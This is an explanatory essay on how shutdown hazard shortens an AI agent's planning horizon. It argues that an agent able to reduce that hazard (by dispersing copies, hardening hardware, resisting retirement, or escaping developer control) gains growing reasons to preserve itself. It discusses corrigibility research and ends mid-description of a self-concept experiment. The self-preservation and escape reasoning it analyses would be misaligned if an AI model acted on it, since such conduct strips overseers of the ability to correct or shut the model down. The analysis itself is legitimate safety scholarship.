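# Self-preservation, hazard and the lengthening of an agent's goal horizon

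## The argument and the terms it needs

An agent that may stop existing at any moment has reason to prefer results that come soon. If it can make its own ending less likely, later results become worth working for, which gives it more reason to stay in existence. Economists have long studied how the risk of death affects the way people plan and save. For AI systems, the practical worry is shutdown, because a system that plans further ahead may have more to lose when someone switches it off.

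Suppose an AI agent manages a timber plantation, and its goal counts only timber sold while the agent is running. It can fell the young trees and sell them in a year for 100 units of payoff, or let them grow and sell them in fifteen years for 300. If there is a 10% chance each year that the owner shuts the agent down, its chance of lasting one year is 0.9, so the early sale is worth 90 in expectation. Its chance of lasting fifteen years is about 0.21, so the late sale is worth about 62, and the agent fells the young trees. If the yearly chance of shutdown is 1% instead, the early sale is worth 99 and the late sale 258, so the best plan is to wait. The agent's best plan switches from selling early to waiting when the yearly chance of shutdown falls below about 7.5%, even though its goal stays the same.

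### Why hazard works like a discount

The yearly chance of shutdown is a rough version of what statisticians call the hazard, written h: the chance per unit of time that something ends the agent, given that it has lasted so far. The survival probability, s(t), is the chance that the agent is still running at time t. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the textbook relation between them. Hazard is the speed at which the survival probability falls, divided by the survival probability itself:

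h(t) = −s′(t) / s(t)

If h is constant and the agent is certainly running at the start, so that s(0) = 1, the solution is

s(t) = exp(−ht)

A 10% yearly chance corresponds to an h of about 0.105, and a 1% chance to an h of about 0.01. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has run for fifty years is as likely to last another year as one that started this morning.

Suppose an agent faces a constant hazard rate of h per year and collects a payoff r at time t only if it is still running. The payoff's expected worth today is r × exp(−ht). An agent in no danger that discounts later payoffs at a rate of h per year also values the payoff at r × exp(−ht), so the two agents rank such payoffs in the same order.

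Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, usually applies the same markdown. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The formulas match when γ = exp(−h), and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) reads γ as the chance, at each step, that the episode continues. The paper shows that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the same value whether rewards are discounted by γ and there is no danger, or rewards are not discounted and the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. The timber agent therefore starts out like a learner with a yearly γ of 0.9 and ends up like one with a γ of 0.99.

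That result depends on the hazard being the same whatever the agent does. The model of Fedus and colleagues meets this condition because it multiplies every transition by the same chance of continuing. If the agent can take an action that halves the hazard, the equivalence no longer holds. An agent in danger gains by taking that action, whereas an agent that only discounts future rewards has no danger to reduce and gains nothing. A designer who sets the discount factor by hand can thus reproduce the short horizon of a threatened agent without giving the agent any reason to remove the threat.

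An agent may also be unsure of its hazard, in which case surviving is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose its beliefs about the hazard start as an exponential distribution with a mean of 10% a year. By Schultheis and colleagues' formula, its average estimate falls to 5% after ten years of survival and to 1% after ninety. The corresponding discount curve is hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.1t), steep at first and then flatter, a result that Fedus and colleagues credit to a 1998 paper by Sozou. So an agent's horizon can lengthen just because it has survived, even if it has done nothing to protect itself. Anyone looking for the feedback in real behaviour has to rule out this explanation.

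The link between danger and impatience is much older than AI. Leung (2000), in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, traces it to Rae in 1834 and Fisher in 1930. The standard formal treatment comes from Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, who weighted the benefit of future consumption by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, writes Yaari's expected lifetime utility as the integral over time of

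s(t) × α(t) × u(c(t))

Here c(t) is consumption at age t, u is the benefit the person gets from it, and α(t) is a further discount unrelated to death. The person then discounts the future at a rate equal to the hazard plus the rate at which α falls.

Economists call that second quantity pure time preference, written ρ. It is a discount on later outcomes that belongs to the goal itself, apart from any risk. *Time discounting and time preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) repeatedly stresses that researchers should keep it separate from the many other considerations that affect choices over time. The separation is essential to the feedback argument because an agent can act to reduce h, but ρ stays the same unless somebody changes the goal. An agent whose payoffs stop when it does has an effective discount rate of ρ + h.

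Bommier shows that, even for people, the sum holds only for someone who is neutral towards risk over length of life. A person who prefers a certain twenty years to an even gamble between ten and thirty will typically discount the future by more than the hazard, even with no pure time preference, because taking good things early insures against a life both short and poor. A fall in hazard can then lengthen that person's horizon by more than the sum predicts. Saving is a noisy measure of how far ahead someone is looking because, as Leung points out, an uncertain lifespan also gives people a reason to save, in case they live longer than expected. The net effect on saving could in theory go either way, though impatience outweighed this motive in almost all of Leung's simulations.

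### Three horizons

"Horizon" has at least three meanings in this subject, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The survival horizon is how long the agent can expect to remain able to act. With a constant hazard h, it is 1/h, so the timber agent's horizon goes from roughly 10 years to roughly 100.

The effective horizon, 1/(ρ + h), measures how far ahead payoffs still count in the agent's choices. A payoff at exactly that distance carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. With no pure time preference (ρ = 0), the effective horizon equals the survival horizon. With a ρ of 5% a year, the same fall in hazard, from 10% to 1%, lengthens the effective horizon only from 6.7 years to 16.7. With a ρ of 20%, an agent that becomes ten times safer in this way still plans almost as it did before, because its horizon lengthens only from 3.3 years to 4.8, which hardly matters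 for decisions as long-term as a forester's.

An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future its intended outcomes lie. The timber agent's goal horizon grew from one year to fifteen only because its goal already gave credit for late sales. An agent whose task is to sell as much as possible this quarter keeps a goal horizon of three months however safe it becomes. An agent whose goal is for trees to be standing in a century, whoever looks after them, has a goal horizon of a century even if it expects to last a week. When a goal doesn't end with the agent, hazard has less effect on how far ahead the agent plans.

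Evaluators of AI models report a "time horizon" that differs from all of these. The research organisation METR uses the phrase for the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, as in the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This measures ability, and a model might carry out a task that takes a person a week without having any stake in what happens afterwards.

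### Survival as a means, and the tolerance of correction

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless something explicitly counteracts those tendencies. His standard example is a robot built to win at chess, which has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, even if nobody gave it a wish to live, because it can't win games once it is unplugged. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. He derived self-preservation by assuming that an agent's goal "extends some way into the future" and that the agent could help to achieve it if it were still around. His argument therefore takes the reach of the goal as a premise, whereas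 the feedback argument treats the reach of planning as something that can grow. Among the critics of the thesis, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to examine what follows if an agent's desires are picked at random, and found biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, neither of which is in itself a bias towards staying in existence.

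An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by those responsible for it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out four minimum requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' power to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents. They studied a simplified version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a goal that would make the agent shut down when the button was pressed without trying to prevent or cause the press. None of their proposals met every condition they had listed. Later work has made parts of the idea precise. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a variant,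 shutdown instructability, and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour.

### The argument in four steps

1. **Hazard shortens the effective horizon.** For an agent whose payoffs stop when it does, this is arithmetic, since 1/(ρ + h) falls as h rises. Whether actual agents behave accordingly is a question of fact. The evidence comes from people whose risk of death changed, and from rulers and company managers whose hold on office is firm or shaky.

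2. **The agent can lower its hazard.** Some of the hazard is controllable, meaning that the agent's own actions can change it, and the rest is not. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro lists ways in which an artificial system might work on the controllable part: harden its hardware, store its data redundantly, disperse copies of itself, and guard against intrusion and manipulation. The timber agent has a tamer option, which is to manage the plantation so well that the owner wants to keep it. Good work and sabotage of the off switch can lower h by the same amount, and only corrigibility separates them. The relevant evidence is experimental: what trained agents and language models do when they have the means to interfere with their own shutdown.

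3. **A longer horizon makes survival worth more.** An agent that earns one unit a year, with no pure time preference, stands to lose about 10 units by ending now if its hazard is 10% a year, and about 100 if its hazard is 1%. Economists have built related models of people. Acharya and Balvers (2004), in *Time Preference and Life Cycle Consumption with Endogenous Survival*, let consumption affect health, and derived a rate of time preference that depends on the inverse of expected remaining lifetime. Survival and patience are then no longer independent facts about a person. To test this step, an experimenter would hold the danger fixed, vary how far ahead the agent's payoffs reach, and measure what the agent gives up to stay running.

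4. **So the agent buys more safety, and the steps repeat.** Soares and colleagues proved a one-off version of the purchase. Suppose the default action earns the agent 100 if nobody presses the button, and carries a 10% chance of a press. Another action earns 95 and cuts that chance to 1%. If shutdown is worth nothing to the agent, the default is worth 90 and the costlier action 94.05, so the agent pays for safety. The default wins only if the designers make shutdown itself worth more than 45 to the agent, and if they set that figure too high the agent has reason to get its own button pressed.

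Feedback requires more than an agent giving something up once to become safer. The added safety must make the agent willing to give up more for further safety, and further safety must be available and worth the sacrifice. That depends on whether returns to safety increase, how much the agent must give up for protection, and how much of the hazard is beyond its control. One act of resistance to shutdown is therefore weak evidence for the loop, because an agent with a fixed long-term goal would resist too. Stronger evidence would come from following one agent through several rounds and measuring its hazard and its planning before and after each gain in safety.

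## How each gain in safety raises the value of the next

Whether an agent keeps buying safety depends on how the worth of each purchase compares with the worth of the one before, and a simple model is enough to work that out. Suppose an agent earns a payoff of u per year for as long as it runs and nothing afterwards, with a constant pure time preference ρ and a constant hazard h. Adding up all its future payoffs, each marked down for delay and for the chance that the agent has ended by then, gives the worth of carrying on:

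V = u / (ρ + h)

This is u multiplied by the effective horizon, so for an agent that earns one unit a year, V is simply its effective horizon in years. A small permanent cut in the hazard raises V by

u / (ρ + h)²

per unit of hazard removed. The square appears because a fall in hazard does two things. Each year it saves the agent a slice of V, and V is bigger for a safer agent. The saving also recurs for as long as the agent lasts, and a safer agent lasts longer. With u = 1 and ρ = 0.01, going from a hazard of 10% a year to 9% adds about 0.9 to V. Going from 2% to 1% adds 16.7, and removing the last percentage point adds 50.

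All of this assumes that u is positive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that idealised learning agents seek their own death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive. In the formula, an agent with u = −1 has a V of about −9 at a hazard of 10% and −50 at a hazard of 1%, so it would give up some reward to be less safe. Adding 2 to every reward would make it give up some reward to survive instead, but would not change the behaviour of an agent that had no influence over how long it ran.

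### Permanent and temporary cuts

An agent can also buy safety for a limited time, for instance by renting a backup server for a year. Halving the hazard for one year is worth roughly half of h × V, which is half of u × h/(ρ + h). If ρ is zero, h cancels out, and the halving is worth half a year's payoff whatever the hazard. An agent with a 1% hazard has ten times as much to lose as one with a 10% hazard, but halving its hazard removes only a tenth as much danger.

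*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) uses this arithmetic to argue against the belief that a high risk of human extinction makes preventing it astronomically important. In the simplest version of the argument, each century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The future is worth v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20% and nearly 1,000v at 0.1%. But removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, whatever r is. Removing the same fraction from every century's risk is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, which grows as r falls. At a risk of 20%, cutting every century's risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century.

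With a positive ρ, temporary protection loses value as the agent gets safer. At a ρ of 1%, halving the hazard for one year is worth about 0.45 of a year's payoff when the hazard is 10%, and 0.25 when it is 1%. If an agent can only get protection one year at a time, becoming safer therefore doesn't make it value further protection more, so the feedback argument needs protection that lasts. The exception is an agent whose payoffs grow. When Thorstad assumes that the value of each century grows linearly, cutting risk by a tenth for one century is worth half the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and fifty times that century's value if the risk is 0.2%.

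Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe the reverse feedback. A selfish person in their model discounts the future at the sum of two hazards, dying alone and dying along with everyone else. Learning that extinction is likelier than they thought makes the person less patient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it, and extinction becomes likelier still. This happens with any protection that cuts the extinction hazard by a fixed absolute amount, such as one percentage point. But if the protection cuts the hazard by a fixed proportion for one year, the person's willingness to pay for it stays the same as the danger grows if ρ is zero, and rises if ρ is positive.

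### Six halvings

This example again uses u = 1 and ρ = 0.01. The agent can permanently halve its hazard as often as it likes, but must immediately give up the same amount of payoff each time. An amount of 10 equals ten years' payoff. The two right-hand columns show the total gain so far minus the total payoff given up so far.

| Halvings bought | Hazard per year | V | Worth of this halving | Balance at a price of 10 | Balance at a price of 15 |
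|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.1 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 16.7 | 7.6 | −2.4 | −7.4 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28.6 | 11.9 | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 44.4 | 15.9 | 5.4 | −9.6 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 61.5 | 17.1 | 12.4 | −7.6 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 76.2 | 14.7 | 17.1 | −7.9 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 86.5 | 10.3 | 17.4 | −12.6 |

If each halving requires giving up 10 units of value, an agent that judges one halving at a time never starts, because the first is worth only 7.6. An agent that plans ahead can see that later gains make up for the early losses by the third halving. It makes six halvings, for a net gain of about 17, and stops because a seventh would be worth only 6.3.

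A short-sighted agent may still start reducing its hazard if someone else makes the first reduction. Suppose the plantation's owner halves the timber agent's hazard, perhaps just by signing a longer contract. The next halving is now worth 11.9 to the agent, which then buys the remaining five itself, one at a time, without any foresight.

If each halving of hazard requires giving up 15 units of value, an agent that starts at a hazard of 10% stays there, because no number of halvings would give it a net gain. An agent that starts at 2.5% halves its hazard twice, for a net gain of about 3. The two agents have the same goal, face the same terms and plan equally well, but they end up with hazards sixteen times apart because one of them started safer. An agent that starts at 5% also stays where it is, but only narrowly, because three halvings would gain it 44.9 units and require giving up 45.

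These results slightly overstate how well the far-sighted agent does, because they let it spend sixty years' earnings on the first day. Suppose instead that it must save its whole payoff for ten years to buy each halving of the hazard, and that its savings earn no interest. At a hazard of 10%, it has a 37% chance of surviving to make the first purchase, and even the best saving plan is worth about 6.7, compared with 9.1 for never saving. An agent that starts at 5% does gain by saving. So if the agent can't borrow, its starting hazard can determine the outcome even at a price of 10.

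### What stops the process

Because of pure time preference, the agent's effective horizon can't exceed 1/ρ, however safe it becomes. In the example, that limit is 100 years. After six halvings the horizon is already 86.5 years, so perfect safety would add only another 13.5.

The value of a halving therefore rises and then falls. It peaks at about 17% of u/ρ, when h = √2 × ρ, or about 1.4% a year in the example. If a halving requires giving up more than this maximum, the process cannot happen. With a ρ of 5%, no halving is ever worth more than about 3.4, so an agent that must give up 10 for one never makes the trade, however safe it is and however well it plans.

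If the payoff u grows at a rate g each year, V becomes u/(ρ + h − g) and its ceiling rises to u/(ρ − g). An agent with ρ = 1% whose payoffs also grow by 1% a year behaves, for this purpose, as if it had no pure time preference.

When ρ is zero, halving the hazard doubles V, so each halving is worth twice as much as the one before, and no constant price per halving can stop the process. At a price of 1,000, an agent that starts at a hazard of 10% would lose money on any plan of nine halvings or fewer, but ten are worth 10,230 and cost 10,000, and each further halving is worth far more than it costs. Such an agent will stop only if the price rises at least as fast as the benefit, roughly doubling each time, or if there is part of the hazard it cannot reduce.

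The ceiling also matters for an agent that doesn't know how safe it can become. Because V rises ever more steeply as h falls, a small chance of near-perfect safety can account for most of V's expected value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects to Thorstad on these grounds, arguing that the future has enormous expected value unless the chance of reducing risk to almost nothing is itself almost zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an agent's hazard will be 10% permanently and a 1% chance that it will be 0.01%. With no pure time preference, its expected V is about 110, and 100 of that comes from the unlikely case. With a ρ of 1%, the expected V is about 10, and the unlikely case contributes only 1. The objection therefore loses most of its force if the agent discounts even slightly.

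### In what sense the agent becomes more patient

The agent's goal, including its ρ of 1%, stays the same throughout. But its effective discount rate drops from 11% to about 1.2%, so an economist who watched its choices without knowing about its hazard would conclude that it had become far more patient.

The change in behaviour can be large. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule for when to collect a growing reward, which is to wait as long as its growth rate exceeds the discount rate. For a reward that grows by the same amount every year, the best time to collect is one divided by the discount rate. An agent whose timber grew this way would fell it after about 9 years at the starting hazard, and after about 86 years once it had made all six purchases.

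Before a far-sighted agent has made itself any safer, it can work out that it will be safe and choose its projects accordingly. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents whose discounting changes with age, and identify which patterns lead an agent to abandon its earlier plans. A fall in hazard that the agent foresees does not have this effect. To compare a payoff in year 30 with one in year 20, the agent needs its ρ and its chance of surviving from year 20 to year 30, and both are the same whether it makes the comparison today or in year 19.

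A far-sighted agent's horizon lengthens when it discovers that it can achieve lasting safety, which may be well before it becomes any safer. A test that looks for longer planning after each gain in safety would detect a short-sighted agent but could miss a far-sighted one.

Expected safety has this effect only if it is fairly close. Thorstad considers a world in which the risk of extinction is 20% a century for a while and then drops permanently to 0.1%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 times the value of a century. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 times the value of a century, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period. Similarly, an agent that expects to become safe only after a long and dangerous wait has little reason to start planning for the distant future.

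An agent can also invest in patience. *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) models a consumer who makes an effort to reduce the discount on future utilities, and mortality is one influence on how far that discount falls. In the terms used here, this consumer lowers ρ, whereas the agent in the feedback argument lowers h and leaves ρ unchanged.

Investments in lowering the hazard and in lowering ρ could reinforce each other. Halving ρ from 1% to 0.5% adds only 0.4 to V at a hazard of 10%, but about 66 after six halvings of the hazard. However, this compares a V calculated with the old ρ to one calculated with the new ρ. By the standard of its present goal, an agent that lowered its ρ would be handing its affairs to a successor that waits too long for everything. Tannira and Bettencourt think that an agent does well to reduce discounting that is merely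 psychological, and note that hazards may be beyond its control. By contrast, an AI system of the kind Omohundro described, which protects its goals from change, would reduce its hazard wherever it could and would not want to change its ρ.

### The same pattern in health economics

Economists who study medical progress have found that gains in human safety also raise the value of further gains. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, model a person whose total hazard is the sum of the hazards from several diseases. Progress against heart disease makes progress against cancer worth more, because the person is more likely to live long enough to benefit from it. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, had already argued that because of this effect, judging a health programme only by its results against the disease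 it targets may greatly understate its benefits.

Murphy and Topel also estimate that a 10% fall in American death rates from all causes would be worth $18.5 trillion to current and future generations. They attribute $3.3 trillion of that, or about 18%, to the earlier fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000. Some of the $3.3 trillion arises because more people were alive in 2000 to benefit, which has no counterpart for a single agent. The share is larger for causes of death that mostly strike late in life, at 22% for heart disease compared with 8% for motor accidents. The mechanism implies this difference, since earlier progress does most to increase the number of people who reach old age.

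*The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing* (Ashwin, Ellison and Scott, 2025), a later study from the same tradition, finds a much stronger effect, but only for one group of diseases. The study sorts 305 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which they do most harm, then calculates what the American population should be willing to pay to reduce each group step by step to zero. For the three groups whose harm peaks in infancy, early adulthood or later adulthood, each step is worth about as much as the one before, or slightly less. For the diseases of ageing, whose harm keeps rising with age, the value rises steeply with each step.

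The explanation starts from a formula for how life expectancy responds to a fall in death rates. The gain at any given age depends on how much the death rate falls, how likely a newborn is to reach that age, and how many years a person of that age has left. Reducing the diseases of ageing increases the last two at the ages when those diseases kill most people, so each reduction increases the gain from the next. Reducing infant diseases has little of this effect, because nearly everyone already reaches the age at which they kill, and they hardly affect how long survivors live. About half of the increasing returns come from better health. The diseases of ageing cause disability as well as death, so reducing them makes the extra years healthier and therefore more worth reaching.

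The point about death rates also applies to an agent that faces more than one danger. Suppose its hazard of 10% consists of 9 percentage points from hardware failure and 1 from intrusion, with ρ still at 1%. If the agent removes the risk of intrusion in two equal steps, the second step is worth only about a tenth more than the first. If it removes the risk of hardware failure in two equal steps, the second is worth more than five times as much as the first. Increasing returns are strong only when the agent is reducing the danger that accounts for most of its hazard.

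Each step in Ashwin and colleagues' study removes one percentage point of the 2023 burden of a group of diseases, so the steps are all the same absolute size. Their result corresponds to the formula u/(ρ + h)², which keeps rising as h falls. It doesn't imply that each successive halving of h would be worth more than the last. The economists in both studies calculated what people should be willing to pay, using models scaled to standard estimates of the value of a statistical life. They didn't observe people spending more on their safety as they became safer.

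### When diminishing returns win

Even if every halving of the hazard takes the same amount of resources, the amount needed per percentage point rises. In the example, the first halving removes five percentage points and the sixth removes about 0.16, so the sixth takes 32 times as much per point. In practice, each halving may also take more resources than the last, because an agent will tend to use the most efficient protection first.

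Murphy and Topel found that the growth in American medical spending was equal to 17% of the value of longer lives in the 1970s, 61% in the 1980s and 49% in the 1990s. For women over 65 and men over 85, spending between 1970 and 2000 grew by more than the added years were worth. These comparisons are rough, since some of the money improved the quality of life and some of the added years had nothing to do with medicine. Still, they suggest that the cost of further safety can rise faster than complementarity raises its value.

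Models in which people choose how much to spend on survival have the same problem, because the people in them stop dying if spending works too well. Guasoni and Huang (2019), in *Consumption, Investment, and Healthcare with Aging*, trace it to Grossman's 1972 model of health. In that model, doubling the investment in health doubles the result, so a wealthy enough person could choose to live forever. Ehrlich and Chuma removed this possibility in 1990 by assuming diminishing returns.

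Guasoni and Huang also assume diminishing returns, with two further restrictions. First, the effect of healthcare depends on the share of wealth spent on it, so being rich isn't enough to prevent death. They point out that Americans in the top 1% of incomes live only about five years longer than those in the middle. Second, a given share does more good when the risk of death is higher. In their model, people spend almost nothing on health when young and a rapidly growing share of their wealth as they age. The people in most danger thus spend the largest share on safety, which is the reverse of what the feedback argument implies.

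Suppose each halving of the hazard takes a fixed share of the agent's output for as long as it runs, as it would if the agent had to spend part of every day on security checks. The agent gains from the halving if that share is less than (h/2)/(ρ + h). In the example, it would give up as much as 45% of its output for the first halving but only 12% for the sixth. Even with no pure time preference, the most it would give up stays at half its output for every halving. The agent's willingness to make sacrifices for safety therefore grows when each sacrifice is made once, such as building a backup site, but may never grow when protection takes a continuing share of its output.

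*Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* (Reif, 2016) shows that people at greater risk of death may be willing to pay more for a longer life once the standard model drops an unrealistic assumption of completeness. One plausible reason is that a person who is about to die has little other use for their savings. The same could be true of an agent whose budget lapses when it is switched off.

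Protecting against one danger doesn't always encourage people to protect against others. The economist Chang studied health investment under competing risks and looked for the conditions under which spending against one cause of death leads people to spend more against another. If those conditions don't hold, some investments become substitutes, so a person who does more about one danger does less about another.

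A model of economic growth by Aschenbrenner, which Thorstad examines at length, is at the other extreme. Society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety, and the risk of extinction rises with the output of goods and falls with the output of safety. As people get richer, extra goods improve their lives less and survival becomes more valuable. Under certain conditions, the best course is to move workers into safety quickly enough to drive the risk towards zero, which leaves a real chance of surviving for billions of years. One of Thorstad's objections is that safeguards can themselves be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it, and some of the people most worried about extinction think developing it would be a mistake. If each new safeguard adds a danger of this kind, extra spending on safety may do little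 to lower the hazard.

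## When the goal outlives the agent

The formula V = u/(ρ + h) assigns no value to anything that happens after the agent ends. This is correct for an agent that values its own reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that death, for such an agent, is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero. But a goal can also be about the world, and events after the agent ends can still affect whether that goal is met.

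Suppose an agent's only goal is for a particular forest to be standing in 200 years. If the owner shuts this forest agent down next week, the forest may still be there in 200 years, which would completely fulfil the goal. An agent that values only its own reward, and has no pure time preference, discounts a distant payoff by the chance that it will be shut down first. At a hazard of 10% a year, it gives a payoff 200 years away about two billionths of its full weight, and at 1% a year, about 14%. The forest agent gives the outcome its full weight at either hazard. Hazard limits how long the forest agent can act, but does not change how far ahead it cares.

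A goal is self-regarding if its payoffs depend on the agent being there to receive them, and world-regarding if they don't. The claim that safety lengthens an agent's horizon was derived for self-regarding goals.

### Hurry without impatience

A world-regarding agent still behaves differently when it is in danger, because it may not get another chance to act. Suppose the forest agent can plant now, which gives the forest a 60% chance of standing in 200 years, or study the soil for ten years and then plant, which gives it a 90% chance. If the agent ends before planting, nobody else will plant the forest. At a hazard of 10% a year, the agent has only a 37% chance of lasting the ten years, so waiting has a 33% chance of success and the agent plants at once. At a hazard of 1% a year, waiting has an 81% chance of success, so the agent waits. The agent plants at once if the hazard is above about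 4% a year.

The timber agent also waited longer as it became safer, so the two would look alike to an observer. But it waited because late sales had become worth more to it, whereas the forest agent had been aiming 200 years ahead all along and waited because it was now likely to be around to do the planting. An observer could tell such agents apart by offering them results that need no further work from them. Suppose a trustee promises to sell either 100 units of timber in a year or 300 in fifteen years, whichever the agent chooses, even if the agent is no longer running by then. An agent that counts only what happens while it runs will take the early sale if its hazard is high, while one that counts all timber, whoever sells it, will take the later sale at any hazard.

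An agent in danger also has more reason to take steps that last without upkeep. Suppose the forest is already growing, and the agent can either guard it in person or sign a permanent covenant that bars everyone from the land, including the agent. If the agent guards the forest, it is safe until the agent ends, then faces a hazard of 2% a year. Under the covenant, the forest faces a hazard of 0.5% a year whether or not the agent survives, so it has a 37% chance of lasting 200 years. With guarding, that chance is 2% if the agent's own hazard is 10% a year, 25% if it is 1%, and 86% if it is 0.1%. The agent therefore signs unless its own hazard is below about 0.7% a year, even though it can never undo the covenant or correct a mistake in it.

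The same reasoning applies to an AI system with a long-term goal that its developers didn't intend. If it expects them to replace it soon with a model that has a different goal, it may try to escape their control early, despite poor odds. If it expects to run for years, it can wait for better odds. Lowering its hazard makes a rash attempt less likely and gives the developers more time to discover the problem, but any attempt it does make may be better prepared.

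Gains in safety can still reinforce each other for a world-regarding agent if the goal needs a lot of the agent's own work. Suppose the forest will survive only if the agent tends it for the first fifty years. At a hazard of 10%, the agent has a 0.7% chance of doing so. Halving the hazard four times raises the chance to 8%, 29%, 54% and 73%. The second and third halvings each add more than the one before, and the fourth adds less because the chance can't exceed 100%. As the agent gets safer, it has reason to plan its own work in year forty, which it was previously unlikely to reach. Its plans for its own actions therefore get longer, while its goal horizon stays at 200 years.

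### People, dynasties and extinction

Growiec and Prettner work out a similar distinction for people. Their selfish person, described earlier, has a discount rate of roughly m + M, where m is the risk in each period of dying alone and M is the risk of human extinction. Someone who values the consumption of their whole dynasty instead multiplies its value, for each period of delay, by

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

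where b is the birth rate. Births replace the people who die, and if the two balance exactly, only the factor 1 − M is left.

Suppose m is 2% a year and M is 0.1%. The selfish person's discount rate is about 2.1%, and that of a dynasty of constant size is 0.1%. If medicine then halves m, and births fall enough to keep the dynasty the same size, the selfish person's rate drops to 1.1% but the dynasty's stays at 0.1%, so making individuals safer does not make the dynasty more patient.

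Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene. Births only partly make up for deaths, because a child inherits about half of each parent's genes. With a constant population, the factor per period becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α), where α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the genetic code a parent passes on. If α is 0.5, the gene's discount rate in the example is about 1.1%, and halving m lowers it to about 0.6%.

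Nobody in the model can use births to hedge against extinction. If M rises by one percentage point, everyone's discount rate rises by the same amount, from 2.1% to 3.1% for the selfish person and from 0.1% to 1.1% for the dynasty. The weight the dynasty gives to a payoff a century away then falls from 90% of its full value to 33%.

Growiec and Prettner's reverse spiral therefore affects people who care about their descendants as well as selfish people. In this spiral, people who acknowledge a danger become more impatient and so do less to prevent it. The calculation depends on people's beliefs about M, which are speculative because extinction has never happened. Growiec and Prettner think that people currently act as if M were close to zero, and that persuading them otherwise could backfire. They allow one exception. If people believed that a particular measure would lower the risk, they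 could approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. This repeats the original feedback argument, in which the prospect of safety makes people patient enough to pay for it. The paper derives the discount rates but doesn't model how people decide what to spend on prevention, so the spiral is an inference from those rates.

In each of these examples, the discount comes from the hazard to whatever the payoffs depend on: the person, the human species or the forest. The forest agent's payoffs don't depend on its own survival, so when it learns that it is less likely to survive, it does more for the distant future now, while it still can.

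### Copies, backups and replacements

Copies of a software agent can form something like a dynasty, a line that can outlast any one of them. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others, and the surviving copies replace any losses at the end of the year. The chance of losing every copy in the same year is then 1% with two copies and 0.1% with three. If there is also a 1% chance each year that the developer retires the model and deletes every copy, the total hazard to a line of three copies is about 1.1% a year, and adding more copies would barely reduce it.

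For such an agent, hardware failure is like the death of one individual, while retirement is like extinction. Copying protects it against hardware failure, so almost the only remaining danger is the developer's decision to retire it. Once an agent that values its copies' rewards has gained all the protection copying offers, it can reduce its own risk much further only by influencing that decision, either through good work or through resistance.

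A backup changes how much an agent loses by being shut down, and the effect depends on which of the two kinds of goal it has. Suppose the owner switches an agent off for twenty years and is certain to restart it. An agent that counts its own rewards and has no pure time preference loses nothing, because the same rewards arrive later. The forest agent may lose everything if the saplings die in the meantime.

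Bostrom argues that keeping the same final goal is in a sense even more fundamental than survival as an instrumental aim. Software agents might easily move between machines or make exact duplicates of themselves, so they needn't care much about preserving one particular implementation as long as something goes on pursuing the goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the underlying argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current goal. An agent that judged them by the new goal might switch to a goal that was easier to achieve.

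There is some experimental evidence that what a language model counts as ceasing to exist depends on what it thinks it is. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights (the numbers that training produces), the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no wishes or values. They then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement.

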